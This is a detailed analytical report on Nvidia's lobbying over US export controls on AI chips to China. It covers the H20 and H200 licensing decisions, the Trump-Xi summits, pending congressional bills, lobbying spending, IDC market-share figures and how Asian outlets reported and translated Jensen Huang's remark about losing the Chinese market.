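The trip gave Huang access to senior Chinese leaders, which is valuable to a company whose sales depend on a political decision, but an executive could get such access without travelling with Trump. Lisa Su, chief executive of Nvidia's competitor AMD, was not on the trip but met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in the same Great Hall days after the state visit. She promised to expand AMD's operations and investment in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lisa Su meets China's vice premier during China visit*. Malay Mail's *AMD’s Su and Nvidia’s Huang approach China market differently* (2026) contrasted her quiet visit with the crowds around Huang and described the two companies' fortunes in China as diverging.

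By calling Huang to the plane, Trump also publicly showed Chinese officials, American officials and investors that Nvidia had his support. This could help in Washington, where the H200 policy had many critics. It was less useful in Beijing, where officials worried about relying on American chips and Trump's enthusiasm for selling them was unlikely to ease that worry.

Huang's presence on the trip also made it more likely that the leaders would discuss Nvidia's problem, because reporters were bound to ask about it and he could raise it himself.

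Huang's presence could not produce an export licence or a Chinese purchase approval. The Commerce Department issues the licences, and the delegation's companies got no exemption from its rules. Reuters reported on 14 May, the day of the ceremony, that Nvidia already had licences covering around ten Chinese buyers but had not delivered any H200s. Lenovo confirmed that it was one of the companies allowed to sell the H200 in China under Nvidia's export licence.

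The timing can make the clearances look like a result of the summit. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had told senators in April that some H200s already had licences. The new information was who the buyers were and how much they could buy. Taking ten customers at the reported limit of 75,000 chips each, and the illustrative price of $30,000 used earlier,

10 × 75,000 = 750,000 chips, and 750,000 × $30,000 = $22.5 billion.

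Nvidia therefore had U.S. permission for a very large amount of business before Huang boarded the plane, but not China's. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Another said two recent regulations on supply-chain security had prompted a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology. China's industry ministry and its planning agency did not answer Reuters' questions.

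Trump could not grant China's approval, but he controlled the American terms. H200s had to pass through the United States before going to China, and officials in Beijing worried that someone might tamper with the chips while they were in the US. According to Fudan University's analysis, accepting the 25% payment and American testing could also look like accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. American officials blamed the deadlock on Chinese reluctance, which the analysis describes as an effect of these conditions rather than the cause of the deadlock.

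This is partly right. An offer to relax the terms would have been more useful than bringing Huang, but it probably would not have been enough. Beijing had discouraged H20 purchases before the American testing rule existed, and it wants to build up domestic suppliers regardless of where Nvidia's chips are tested.

### What officials said about chips at the summit

Greer told Bloomberg Television that chip export controls were "not a major topic of discussion," then said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." He added that China would decide whether to approve H200 purchases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). Chen and colleagues took his comments to mean a breakthrough was still far off.

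Trump gave a different impression on the flight home. He said China had not approved H200 purchases "because they chose not to, they want to develop their own". He added, "But it did come up and I think something could happen on that", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). According to Fudan University, he had first said that the issue "didn't come up".

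Greer and Trump may both have been right. Greer was describing the previous day's meeting in comments Bloomberg published at 8:13 a.m. Beijing time on 15 May, while Trump spoke after both days of the summit. They were also talking about different things. Export controls are American rules, whereas H200 purchases were waiting for a Chinese decision, so the leaders could have mentioned the purchases without negotiating over export controls. Huang or another executive might also have raised the purchases while speaking about company business. We can't know how serious any conversation was because Trump's answers were contradictory, and he described no commitment by Xi.

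The Chinese government announced nothing on the H200. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned the technology competition. It found little movement on chip export controls despite Huang's "highly publicized presence". Beijing did say that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, but talks about AI risks do not authorize chip imports.

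Xi didn't press Trump for better access to chips, although China had for years asked the United States to relax its restrictions. By May, China was itself restricting imports of American chips, and *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (Trivium China, 2026) concluded that easing the controls was no longer one of Beijing's top priorities. This made Huang less useful to Trump as well as to Nvidia, since offering H200s gives the United States little leverage if China is already turning them away.

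American officials were not united behind further sales either. After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged to NBC News that Trump had allowed China to buy certain chips. But he said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could reverse engineer it and overtake the United States, according to Fudan University.

Trump and Xi had discussed Nvidia before, with a similar result. After their meeting in October 2025, Trump said they had talked about the company's access to China in general, and that Nvidia itself would continue the conversation with Beijing. He had not discussed approving sales of Blackwell chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). In May, Huang was in Beijing for the talks, but the question of Nvidia's access was still left to the Chinese authorities.

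Two months later, Chinese officials allowed a few companies to buy H200s. The trip may have helped, but the shortage of computing power is a simpler explanation. Chen and colleagues had reported in May that the shortage was already forcing many Chinese AI services to ration access. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that summer came to less than 3% of the 750,000 chips that ten American-approved customers could have bought.

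### The White House dinner in September

Three weeks before Xi's return visit to Washington for a summit in September, Lutnick played down hopes of a deal on chips. He told CNBC that Trump had offered to sell some to China, but that China had raised concerns and not bought them, so the offer was no longer needed, according to 정 (2026), in *미·중 정상회담서 '반도체 규제 완화' 빠질 듯⋯AI는 논의*. He did not expect an easing of export controls to be a main subject of the summit. He left out the small deliveries made that summer, but his comments were a marked change from Trump's "something could happen". On 19 September, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that Chinese customs was still blocking H200s that Washington had licensed.

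Trump gave a state dinner for Xi at the White House on 24 September, and Huang sat at the leaders' table with his wife, Lori. Going by the seating order in The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026), only Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, and Xi's wife, Peng Liyuan, sat between the Huangs and Xi. Musk and AMD's Su were also at the table, while US Vice-President JD Vance sat elsewhere. A chief executive could hardly have had better access that evening, and Su got it without joining Trump's delegation to Beijing.

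The summit again produced no announcement on chip sales. It advanced new arrangements for trade and investment and launched the AI dialogue, but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance* (Rao, 2026) described minor trade concessions, a Chinese pledge of more student visas and two pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. The governments also extended their tariff truce until 10 January 2027.

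This time American officials did not suggest that a chip deal might follow. The day after the dinner, Greer said the two sides had agreed to shield some goods from future trade disputes, including American farm products and medical devices and Chinese consumer goods. He said the talks did not cover the small quantity of advanced American chips that need licences, which he called "the crown jewels of American technology", according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). That description also excludes the H200, which needs a licence, although "crown jewels" suits Blackwell better than the H200, an older chip that Trump had already agreed to sell.

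## How Nvidia lobbied over US chip policy toward China

The National reported during Trump's Beijing trip that Huang had spent more than a year lobbying politicians in Washington and arguing in public for looser export rules before he boarded Air Force One in May 2026. Nvidia wanted to be free of the rules altogether, so the H200 licences it held by then were less than it had sought.

Huang dealt with Trump in person. Nvidia's general counsel handled much of the contact with officials, and a small registered team lobbied Congress and the federal agencies. Huang also argued the company's case in speeches and interviews, including the one where he made the May remark.

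### Huang's meetings with Trump

In early April 2025, Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The chip industry widely expected the government to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. On 9 April, Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) reported that the White House had backed off the restrictions. But that same day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20.

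In July 2025 Huang met Trump in Washington and then Chinese officials in Beijing, and announced that H20 licences were on the way. In late October he opened Nvidia's first conference in Washington and then left for South Korea, where Trump was about to meet Xi, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Makes His Case for China Trade*. On 3 December he and Trump discussed export controls, but he declined to give reporters details (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025)). Lutnick told CNBC that Huang and Trump had met more than a dozen times about the H200 before Trump made his decision, according to Gill's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*.

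Trump also sought out Huang, phoning him in September 2026 from the stage of the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. On the call, Trump said robots would not take over the world. The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) contrasts this with the safety rules that Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for that month.

Nvidia also pledged $25 million to Trump's planned White House ballroom, according to *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026). There is no direct evidence that Trump changed any chip policy in return. Barber suggests comparing Nvidia's treatment with that of other companies seeking permission to sell to China. AMD, the obvious comparison, got similar terms in both 2025 and 2026. This is only weak evidence against a special favour to Nvidia, because AMD would also have gained from any general loosening that Nvidia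 won.

### Contact with the Commerce Department and Congress

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Lutnick, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. In December 2026 Huang told two House committees that Teter was in charge of export compliance, customer checks and dealings with government agencies. This account comes from a summary by one committee's Republican majority, quoted in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also cites a CNN report that Teter helped shape the export rules Nvidia must follow.

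Teter was therefore responsible both for obeying the rules and for trying to influence them. This gave him practical knowledge to offer officials and an obvious reason to want looser rules.

Kessler pressed his Commerce Department staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. He may just have been carrying out a policy the president had announced, so his haste is weak evidence of Nvidia's influence.

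Huang also lobbied Congress himself. On the day of his December 2025 meeting with Trump, he met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors. Some senators called the discussion productive, but John Kennedy of Louisiana remained sceptical about selling advanced chips to China. Democrats, who were not present, called for Huang to testify in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*.

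### Registered lobbying and what Nvidia spent

US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report each quarter what they spent and which issues they raised. Nvidia did little lobbying until recently. In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two lobbying firms $80,000 each, and a year later its quarterly spending was close to $1 million, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Legis1 and Quiver Quantitative, two services that track the disclosures, put its spending at $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.46 million in the fourth.

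Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia (2026) reported another $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026.

The increase is steep, but Nvidia still spends far less than other large technology companies. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025 and Amazon $17.89 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, both much smaller than Nvidia, outspent it in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Anthropic, which has backed strict chip controls, spent nearly $2 million that quarter, and export controls were among its main lobbying subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

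The $4.9 million is a trivial sum for Nvidia, which took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the quarter to April 2026.

These figures leave out much of the lobbying effort. The first-quarter filing names five lobbyists, and neither Huang nor Teter is among them. The law counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive can meet the president repeatedly without registering. The figures also don't show the full scale of industry campaigns. CBS News reported that Teter, a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, helped direct the association's lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. That appears to be the association's money, spent on behalf of many companies, so adding it to Nvidia's total would be a mistake.

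The filing shows that the registered lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the White House science office about trade. Several had worked in government. Stewart Barber had been at the White House and the US trade representative's office during Trump's first term. Zachary Isakowitz had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee for part of Isakowitz's tenure. The committee handles most of the chip export bills. Others had worked for Democrats, including Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Zoe Lofgren.

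### Huang's description of Nvidia as an educator

In 2025 Huang said Nvidia was an educator of governments, not an advocate. This was partly true, since officials deciding whether to release the H200 needed to know how it compared with Huawei's products, and few people know more about that than Huang. But most lobbying also involves giving officials information.

In September 2025, Huang called for fewer export controls and said the government should let Nvidia "compete" in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025). At a conference in Washington a month later, he said America would benefit most from having its technology available in China "to win the hearts and minds of their developers". In the spring of 2026, on the Special Competitive Studies Project's podcast, he complained that technology executives with a "God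 complex" were spreading hysteria about AI and making it harder for American chips to gain share in Chinese markets.

Nvidia's own filings also list lobbying on specific bills, and by September 2026 the company was asking the administration to remove or soften parts of the defence bill, which is advocacy in the ordinary sense. Huang may well have taught officials a lot about chips, but his company stood to gain billions of dollars in sales if they agreed with him.

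### The case for selling chips to China and its critics

Huang's argument varies a little from one speech to the next, but the main steps are these:

1. Export controls do not stop China from developing advanced AI.
2. They push Chinese customers towards Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which use the money to improve their products.
3. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips stop writing software for them.
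4. The United States therefore loses influence over how people build and use AI around the world.

Huang concludes that Washington should let Nvidia sell competitive chips in China. By September 2025, Trump administration officials were making much the same case, saying it was good for national security if Chinese companies relied on American technology instead of Huawei's (Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025)).

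#### Do the controls hold back Chinese AI?

The best-known evidence that US export controls fail is R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. It rivalled some of the best American models, although DeepSeek had trained it on a cheaper chip, the H800, which Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. Gizmodo concluded that Chinese developers did not need Nvidia's best hardware. R1 shows what skilled engineers can do with a slowed-down Nvidia chip, but we can infer much less from it about what they could do without Nvidia chips.

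Critics of the sales don't need to claim that controls stop Chinese AI altogether. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that computing power is scarce enough for a large sale to help China close the gap. A rough calculation suggests how large. The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory. If the ten Chinese buyers approved by May had taken their full 750,000 chips, they would have had the equivalent of about 750,000 extra H100s. Chinese companies' total computing power, at home and abroad, was projected above to be about 3.3 million H100s at the end of 2026, so the purchase would be equivalent to

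750,000 / 3,300,000 ≈ 23%

of it. The total is itself a rough estimate, but an addition on this scale would clearly matter to companies that ration access to their AI services.

Huang answers that these companies have other suppliers, above all Huawei. Chinese chip factories are running near capacity, so his argument is persuasive only over a period of several years.

#### Do they fund Huawei?

Chinese chip development sped up after the H20 ban of April 2025. According to Gizmodo, shares in Chinese chip companies rose so sharply that one of them, Cambricon, warned investors about overheating.

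The main objection is that Beijing wants self-reliance whatever Washington does. If Beijing keeps Nvidia's chips out anyway, lifting American controls would take little business away from Huawei. Huang could reply that the controls gave China its reason to seek self-reliance and gave Huawei the customers it needed to become a serious alternative. Wu Xinbo's account of Chinese thinking supports the first claim. But even if the controls started China's push for self-reliance, lifting them might not reverse it.

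This step of the argument also doesn't match the policy Nvidia won. To deprive Huawei of customers, the United States would have to sell China very large numbers of very good chips. Administration officials considered letting everything through to overwhelm Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), but Trump chose to allow an older chip, and the Commerce Department then capped its sales. Sales on those terms still give Chinese laboratories more computing power but leave much of the market to Huawei.

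#### Would losing Chinese developers matter?

At the Washington conference, Huang said a policy that made America lose "half of the world's AI developers" would hurt it more than it hurt China. Developers write AI programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which runs only on Nvidia's chips, so moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting code. Once a company has done that work, it has less reason to return to Nvidia, and its engineers build tools that make the move easier for others.

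An obvious objection is that this is mainly a loss to Nvidia, since American security does not clearly depend on whose programming tools Chinese developers prefer. In reply, Huang noted that China produces a great deal of open-source software, which anyone can copy and adapt, and warned that if Americans withdrew from China, they might be "ill-prepared" when that software spread around the world. If popular Chinese models ran best on Ascend chips, a buyer in a third country might choose Ascend too.

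This is probably the strongest part of Huang's case, but also the hardest to check. Many Chinese companies still train their models on Nvidia chips, including chips they rent abroad, so they have not abandoned CUDA yet.

#### Influence and military use

If Chinese companies depend on American chips, Washington can threaten to cut them off. But each time it does so, as with the H20, it gives China more reason to reduce that dependence. Using this influence therefore weakens it, which is a problem for both Huang and supporters of strict controls.

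The military objection to chip sales applies regardless of market share. The United States limits the sales to keep them from helping China's armed forces, and the H200 rule relies on buyers' promises not to put the chips to military use. According to Lawfare, some critics think no such condition can work and that the only sensible policy is to ban exports of all AI chips to China. Huang's remark that China already has "more than ample" technology for national security does not fully answer the objection, because the armed forces could use a better model from a civilian laboratory without buying any chips themselves.

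Huang's argument depends on Chinese chips being good enough to make export controls futile, but poor enough that Chinese developers would return to Nvidia if they could. Both can be true, since Huawei can make a usable chip that customers like less than Nvidia's and cannot get in sufficient numbers. But in that case the controls do hurt China, and the dispute is about whether slowing Chinese laboratories now is worth strengthening Huawei later.

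### How much influence Nvidia had on the H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia asked to resume H20 sales, and the US government agreed in July 2025 in exchange for the 15% payment. Gizmodo attributes the decision to a months-long effort by Huang. In its announcement, Nvidia mentioned his meeting with Trump and the assurance of licences but did not say that the meeting led to the assurance.

Washington was loosening other controls at the same time. On 2 July the Commerce Department lifted licence requirements on chip-design software, which it had imposed only in May, according to S&P Global. Nvidia doesn't sell that software, so Huang's campaign for the H20 probably wasn't the reason. Trade negotiations with Beijing are a more likely explanation, and they could explain the H20 decision as well. The Congressional Research Service notes that some former officials objected to making national security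 decisions in return for trade concessions or revenue. Huang's lobbying probably helped, perhaps by persuading Trump that the H20 was a minor concession, but the outcome might have been the same without it.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the H200. Huang and Trump had discussed the chip repeatedly, and according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Huang stressed that it was important to keep Chinese developers on American technology. Trump announced the decision five days after their December meeting, and Kessler made a similar argument in defense of the rule when the Commerce Department issued it in January.

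A person familiar with the deliberations gave Bloomberg a somewhat different reason, saying Trump had concluded that the H200 was a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. He could have heard that from Huang, his own officials or both. This reasoning leaves out how few such systems Huawei can make.

Trump didn't give Nvidia all it wanted. Blackwell remained off limits, and Washington's cut rose to 25%. Before the decision, Huang told reporters he was unsure whether China would accept the H200. He was therefore lobbying hard for permission that he knew might bring no sales, which makes sense if he thought Washington was the only government he could influence.

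### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have required American chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Huang opposed forcing companies to give American customers priority, according to AllMind AI's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang after discussion about export controls*.

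Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) reported that the Senate easily passed the measure on 9 October 2025 despite the industry's efforts to block it. Its supporters wanted it in the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that attracts unrelated proposals because Congress always passes it. In November the White House asked members of Congress to oppose the measure, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*. Lawmakers then left the measure out of the final bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a massive lobbying win for Nvidia.

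Lawfare attributes the omission to lobbying by both the White House and Nvidia, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. The industry had failed to stop the measure in the Senate, and the main change afterwards was that the White House joined in. This suggests that Nvidia's access to Trump helped it more than its lobbying of senators. But the final text also needed the agreement of the House, where opinion may have differed. The administration also had its own reason to object, since the act would have limited its freedom to decide on chip sales just as it was considering the H200.

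The GAIN AI Act has not become law, but part of it survives in the H200 rule of January 2026, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Nvidia therefore avoided a statute but got a similar condition in its licences, which a future administration could remove more easily. In November 2026 lawmakers were concentrating on four other bills, and nothing in Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) suggests that they were still pressing for the act.

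### The Chip Security Act and the bills that followed

The Chip Security Act, one of those four, would require companies to track the location of advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, has argued that Chinese companies buy what they legally can and steal the rest. The Semiconductor Industry Association strongly opposes the bill and objects to "complex, costly, and unproven security features", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

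Nvidia listed the bill in its lobbying disclosures for the second half of 2025 and again in early 2026. These disclosures do not include a company's position, but Nvidia is a member of the association and had reason to dislike the idea, because talk of tracking features had already helped discourage Chinese customers from buying the H20.

The AI OVERWATCH Act worried the company for a different reason. Under it, Huang could no longer hope to win approval for Blackwell sales to China by persuading Trump. The act would let Congress review AI chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 21 January 2026 would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Officials already refuse such sales by default, but a president could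 not lift a statutory ban alone.

In July 2026 Senate leaders prepared to add both bills to the new defence bill, along with the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) describes this as a big win for the bills' supporters and notes significant opposition across the technology industry. By then the Senate version had shortened the Blackwell ban to 18 months, though it's not clear who asked for the change.

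Nvidia and AMD spent September lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supported the bills, warned that corporate profit could override security policy. In late October, White House officials gave congressional staff their comments on the export measures (The Information, *Nvidia's Next Headache*).

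None of these bills had become law by the end of October, but it is doubtful how much credit Nvidia's lobbyists deserve for the delay. The chip provisions were part of the Senate's defence bill, which stalled after Democrats voted in July against opening debate on it because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran.

The fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad. It threatened the overseas business that had partly replaced Nvidia's lost sales in China. Nvidia listed it in the first quarter of 2026, along with AI OVERWATCH and the Chip Security Act, but not the MATCH Act. That bill would mostly hurt Nvidia's Chinese competitors by making it harder for their suppliers to produce chips, so Nvidia had less reason to fight it.

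All four bills were still pending on 3 December 2026, but the scandal that began in November had revived interest in them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Congress could add the measures to the defence bill, which Trump would have to sign to get the military spending he wants. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the bills up to a 65% chance of passing.

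### How "we have lost China" helps Nvidia's case

Huang's statements that Nvidia has lost the Chinese market help the case for selling there. If Nvidia held 95% of the market before the controls and has almost none of it now, the controls appear to have helped Huawei. The loss also makes further restrictions seem pointless, because it suggests that China has already found other suppliers. Politicians can also grasp a large American company's loss of a market to a Chinese competitor more easily than an estimate of how many months a chip shortage delays an AI model.

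Huang's claim helped Nvidia's lobbying, but the company's accounts and independent forecasts largely support it. He was speaking to investors on the day Nvidia reported its results, when a false statement about sales would have exposed the company to lawsuits. He had said much the same in October 2025, before Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, and he kept saying it after Nvidia had its licences. If he had exaggerated the loss only to win those licences, he might have stopped once Nvidia had them, though he still had reason to seek approval for Blackwell sales and to oppose bills in Congress.

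Huang's stake in the policy is a better reason to doubt his explanation for the loss than to doubt the loss itself. By saying "We've evacuated that market," he implied that American policy had caused the loss and that changing the policy would remedy it. Supporters of controls can accept every sales figure and still reject that remedy, since Beijing was keeping out chips that Washington had already licensed.

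## How Asian media connected the remark with the Beijing visit

Trump's Beijing trip lasted from 13 to 15 May 2026, and Huang made the "largely conceded" remark in a CNBC interview on 20 May. Asian outlets returned to Nvidia's troubles in China twice that autumn, in mid-September after news that Huang would attend Trump's White House dinner for Xi, and in mid-October after new market figures came out. Any October article that linked the remark to the trip was therefore describing events five months old. In an interview with Fortune that month, Huang called the opportunity in China "large and growing" and made no new admission.

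On 22 July the Chinese portal Sina carried an interview headlined *黄仁勋：AI已为中国带来新机遇* (2026) ("Jensen Huang: AI has already brought China new opportunities"). Xinhua, China's state news agency, had reported the interview on 14 May, while Huang was in Beijing with Trump. A reader who saw only the headline and the July date could have taken it for a new, optimistic statement made in the same month that Beijing let a few companies buy H200s.

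### Which articles mention both events

CNBC paired the remark with the Beijing visit before any Asian outlet is known to have done so. Its article on the interview, in the copy on Ubirata Online, opens with an AFP photograph of Huang waving after the welcome ceremony at the Great Hall of the People, with a caption that gives only the place and date. CNBC writes further down that Huang was a late addition to the summit and that the visit "did little to clarify" whether China would get the H200. CNBC is judging the visit there by its effect on Nvidia's sales, but it doesn't present the remark as a result of the trip. An outlet that reprinted the article or the photograph would have repeated the pairing without adding an argument of its own.

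The September articles drew on reports by Reuters and CNBC that Huang would attend the dinner. 정, writing for the South Korean outlet iNews24 on 16 September, mentions both the trip and the remark but never suggests that the trip led to the remark. 정 mentions the trip in the third paragraph, as an earlier occasion when Huang attended a state banquet with Xi, and the remark at the end, after three paragraphs on American export controls and Chinese import limits. 정 also asks whether Huang can revive Nvidia's business in China.

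In Thailand, the news site RYT9 (2026) mentioned the trip and Xi's banquet but not the remark. Another South Korean reporter, 이 (2026), in *젠슨 황 엔비디아 CEO, 트럼프·시진핑 국빈 만찬 참석한다*, mentioned the trip but neither the banquet nor the remark, and wrote that Huang had served as a bridge in negotiations between the United States and China. The evidence for this role is thin. 이 describes Huang as part of a small, select delegation, although the White House had left him off its published list of 17 executives. 이 also calls chip export controls a core topic of the September summit, but Lutnick had told CNBC that he did not expect them to be one.

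In October, Asian media covered a market report by the research firm IDC that Reuters had seen. In mainland China, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reported on it on 13 October. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reposted a version from India's Economic Times the same day. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) followed on 14 October. In Taiwan, 劉's *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (2026) reported the figures on 20 October.

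凤凰网 and 劉 add that Huang has repeatedly criticised American export controls for handing the Chinese market to Huawei. 凤凰网 does not mention the Beijing trip, and the other three articles are also about market shares. Their pictures do not connect the remark with the trip either. 凤凰网 captions its photograph only "Nvidia", and 劉's caption is about market shares.

The main Vietnamese outlets that follow Nvidia (VnExpress, Thanh Niên, Tuổi Trẻ, GenK and CafeF) have no known October article connecting the two events, though one may exist. The known Vietnamese articles start in mid-November with GenK's *Jensen Huang rời NVIDIA “cả thế giới đều buồn”* (2026), followed by Đỗ's *Ông Trump muốn ông Jensen Huang trở lại NVIDIA* (2026) and VnExpress' *Lý do Tổng thống Trump can thiệp để 'giải cứu' Jensen Huang* (2026). They cover Huang's resignation and Trump's efforts to bring him back. 정's September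 article is therefore the clearest Asian example of the two events appearing side by side, though 정 doesn't argue for a link.

### The 34% share behind the October articles

The IDC figures that prompted the October coverage fit Huang's complaint poorly, because Nvidia was still the largest supplier of AI chips in China in the half-year when he said it had largely conceded the market. It shipped 678,000 there from January to June 2026, which was 44% fewer than a year earlier but 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%.

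The figures also show that Huawei was not the only winner. A 44% fall to 678,000 means that Nvidia had shipped about

678,000 / 0.56 ≈ 1.21 million

chips in the first half of 2025, so it lost roughly 530,000. Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000, a gain of at most 272,000, or about half of what Nvidia lost. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks also shipped more than a year before. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlun 4% and Hygon 3%.

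IDC's 34% is also far above the roughly 8% that Bernstein forecast for all of 2026. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing to China after June, its full-year share would fall to 8% only if the market were more than three times as large in the second half as in the first. The two firms were presumably measuring different things. IDC's shipment figures count a weak processor the same as a strong one, so a share of revenue or computing power could be very different.

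凤凰网 notes that IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34% by product or say whether it included the B200 and B300. Both are Blackwell chips, which officials refuse by default to license for China. If the 34% includes them, some probably arrived through diversion, in which controlled chips go to a buyer or country they were not licensed for.

Nvidia's own statements narrow the possibilities a little. At the illustrative H200 price of $30,000,

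678,000 × $30,000 ≈ $20.3 billion.

Direct sales on that scale would contradict Nvidia's statement to investors in May that it had earned nothing from the H200 in China. Most of the chips IDC counted were probably cheaper products that Nvidia may sell freely, or chips that reached China through other sellers. In either case, Huang could be right that Nvidia had largely lost the market for powerful AI chips but wrong about AI chips in general. 凤凰网 prints his complaint next to the 34% figure without commenting on the tension between them.

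### What translation did to Huang's words

Huang said of Huawei and China's AI chip market, "We've really largely conceded that market to them." The Korean and Chinese versions differ from his words on how much of the market Nvidia lost, who gained it and who was responsible.

| Source | Wording | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 정, September | 상당 부분을 내줬다 | gave up a considerable part |
| 凤凰网, October | 迫使英伟达将……拱手让给华为 | forced Nvidia to hand over … to Huawei without a fight |
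| 劉, October | 迫使美國企業將……拱手讓給華為 | forced American companies to hand over … to Huawei without a fight |

정's Korean wording is closest to Huang's original remark. It keeps the force of "largely" and presents the sentence as the gist of what Huang meant, not as a quotation. It doesn't say to whom Nvidia conceded the market, though 정 has just said that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers grew while American restrictions continued.

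Both Chinese versions use 拱手 (*gǒngshǒu*), which literally means cupping one's hands in front of the chest, a traditional gesture of respect. With a verb of giving, it means to surrender something without resistance. Combined with "forced", it oddly suggests that the US government compelled Nvidia to give up the market willingly. The wording also leaves out "largely" and names only Huawei, although Huang's "them" could have meant all the local chip companies.

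Both Chinese sentences summarise criticism that Huang had made many times, and neither is presented as a translation of the CNBC interview. Both value the lost market at $50 billion, a figure he had used in 2025. A reader who saw one of them in October could still easily have taken it for a single recent statement. 劉 extends the loss from Nvidia to American companies in general, which is closer to how Huang argues in Washington than to what he told CNBC about his own firm.

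凤凰网's version also omits the Chinese government's role. 劉 and China Money Network both report that Beijing promotes domestic chips and requires Chinese companies to get approval before importing Nvidia chips that comply with American rules. All three articles go back to Reuters' account of the IDC report, so 凤凰网 probably cut these points. Its readers learned only that American controls had restricted Nvidia's supply and that local competitors had expanded. Omitting the import approvals makes Huang's complaint look like a full explanation of Nvidia's losses, although it is only a partial one.

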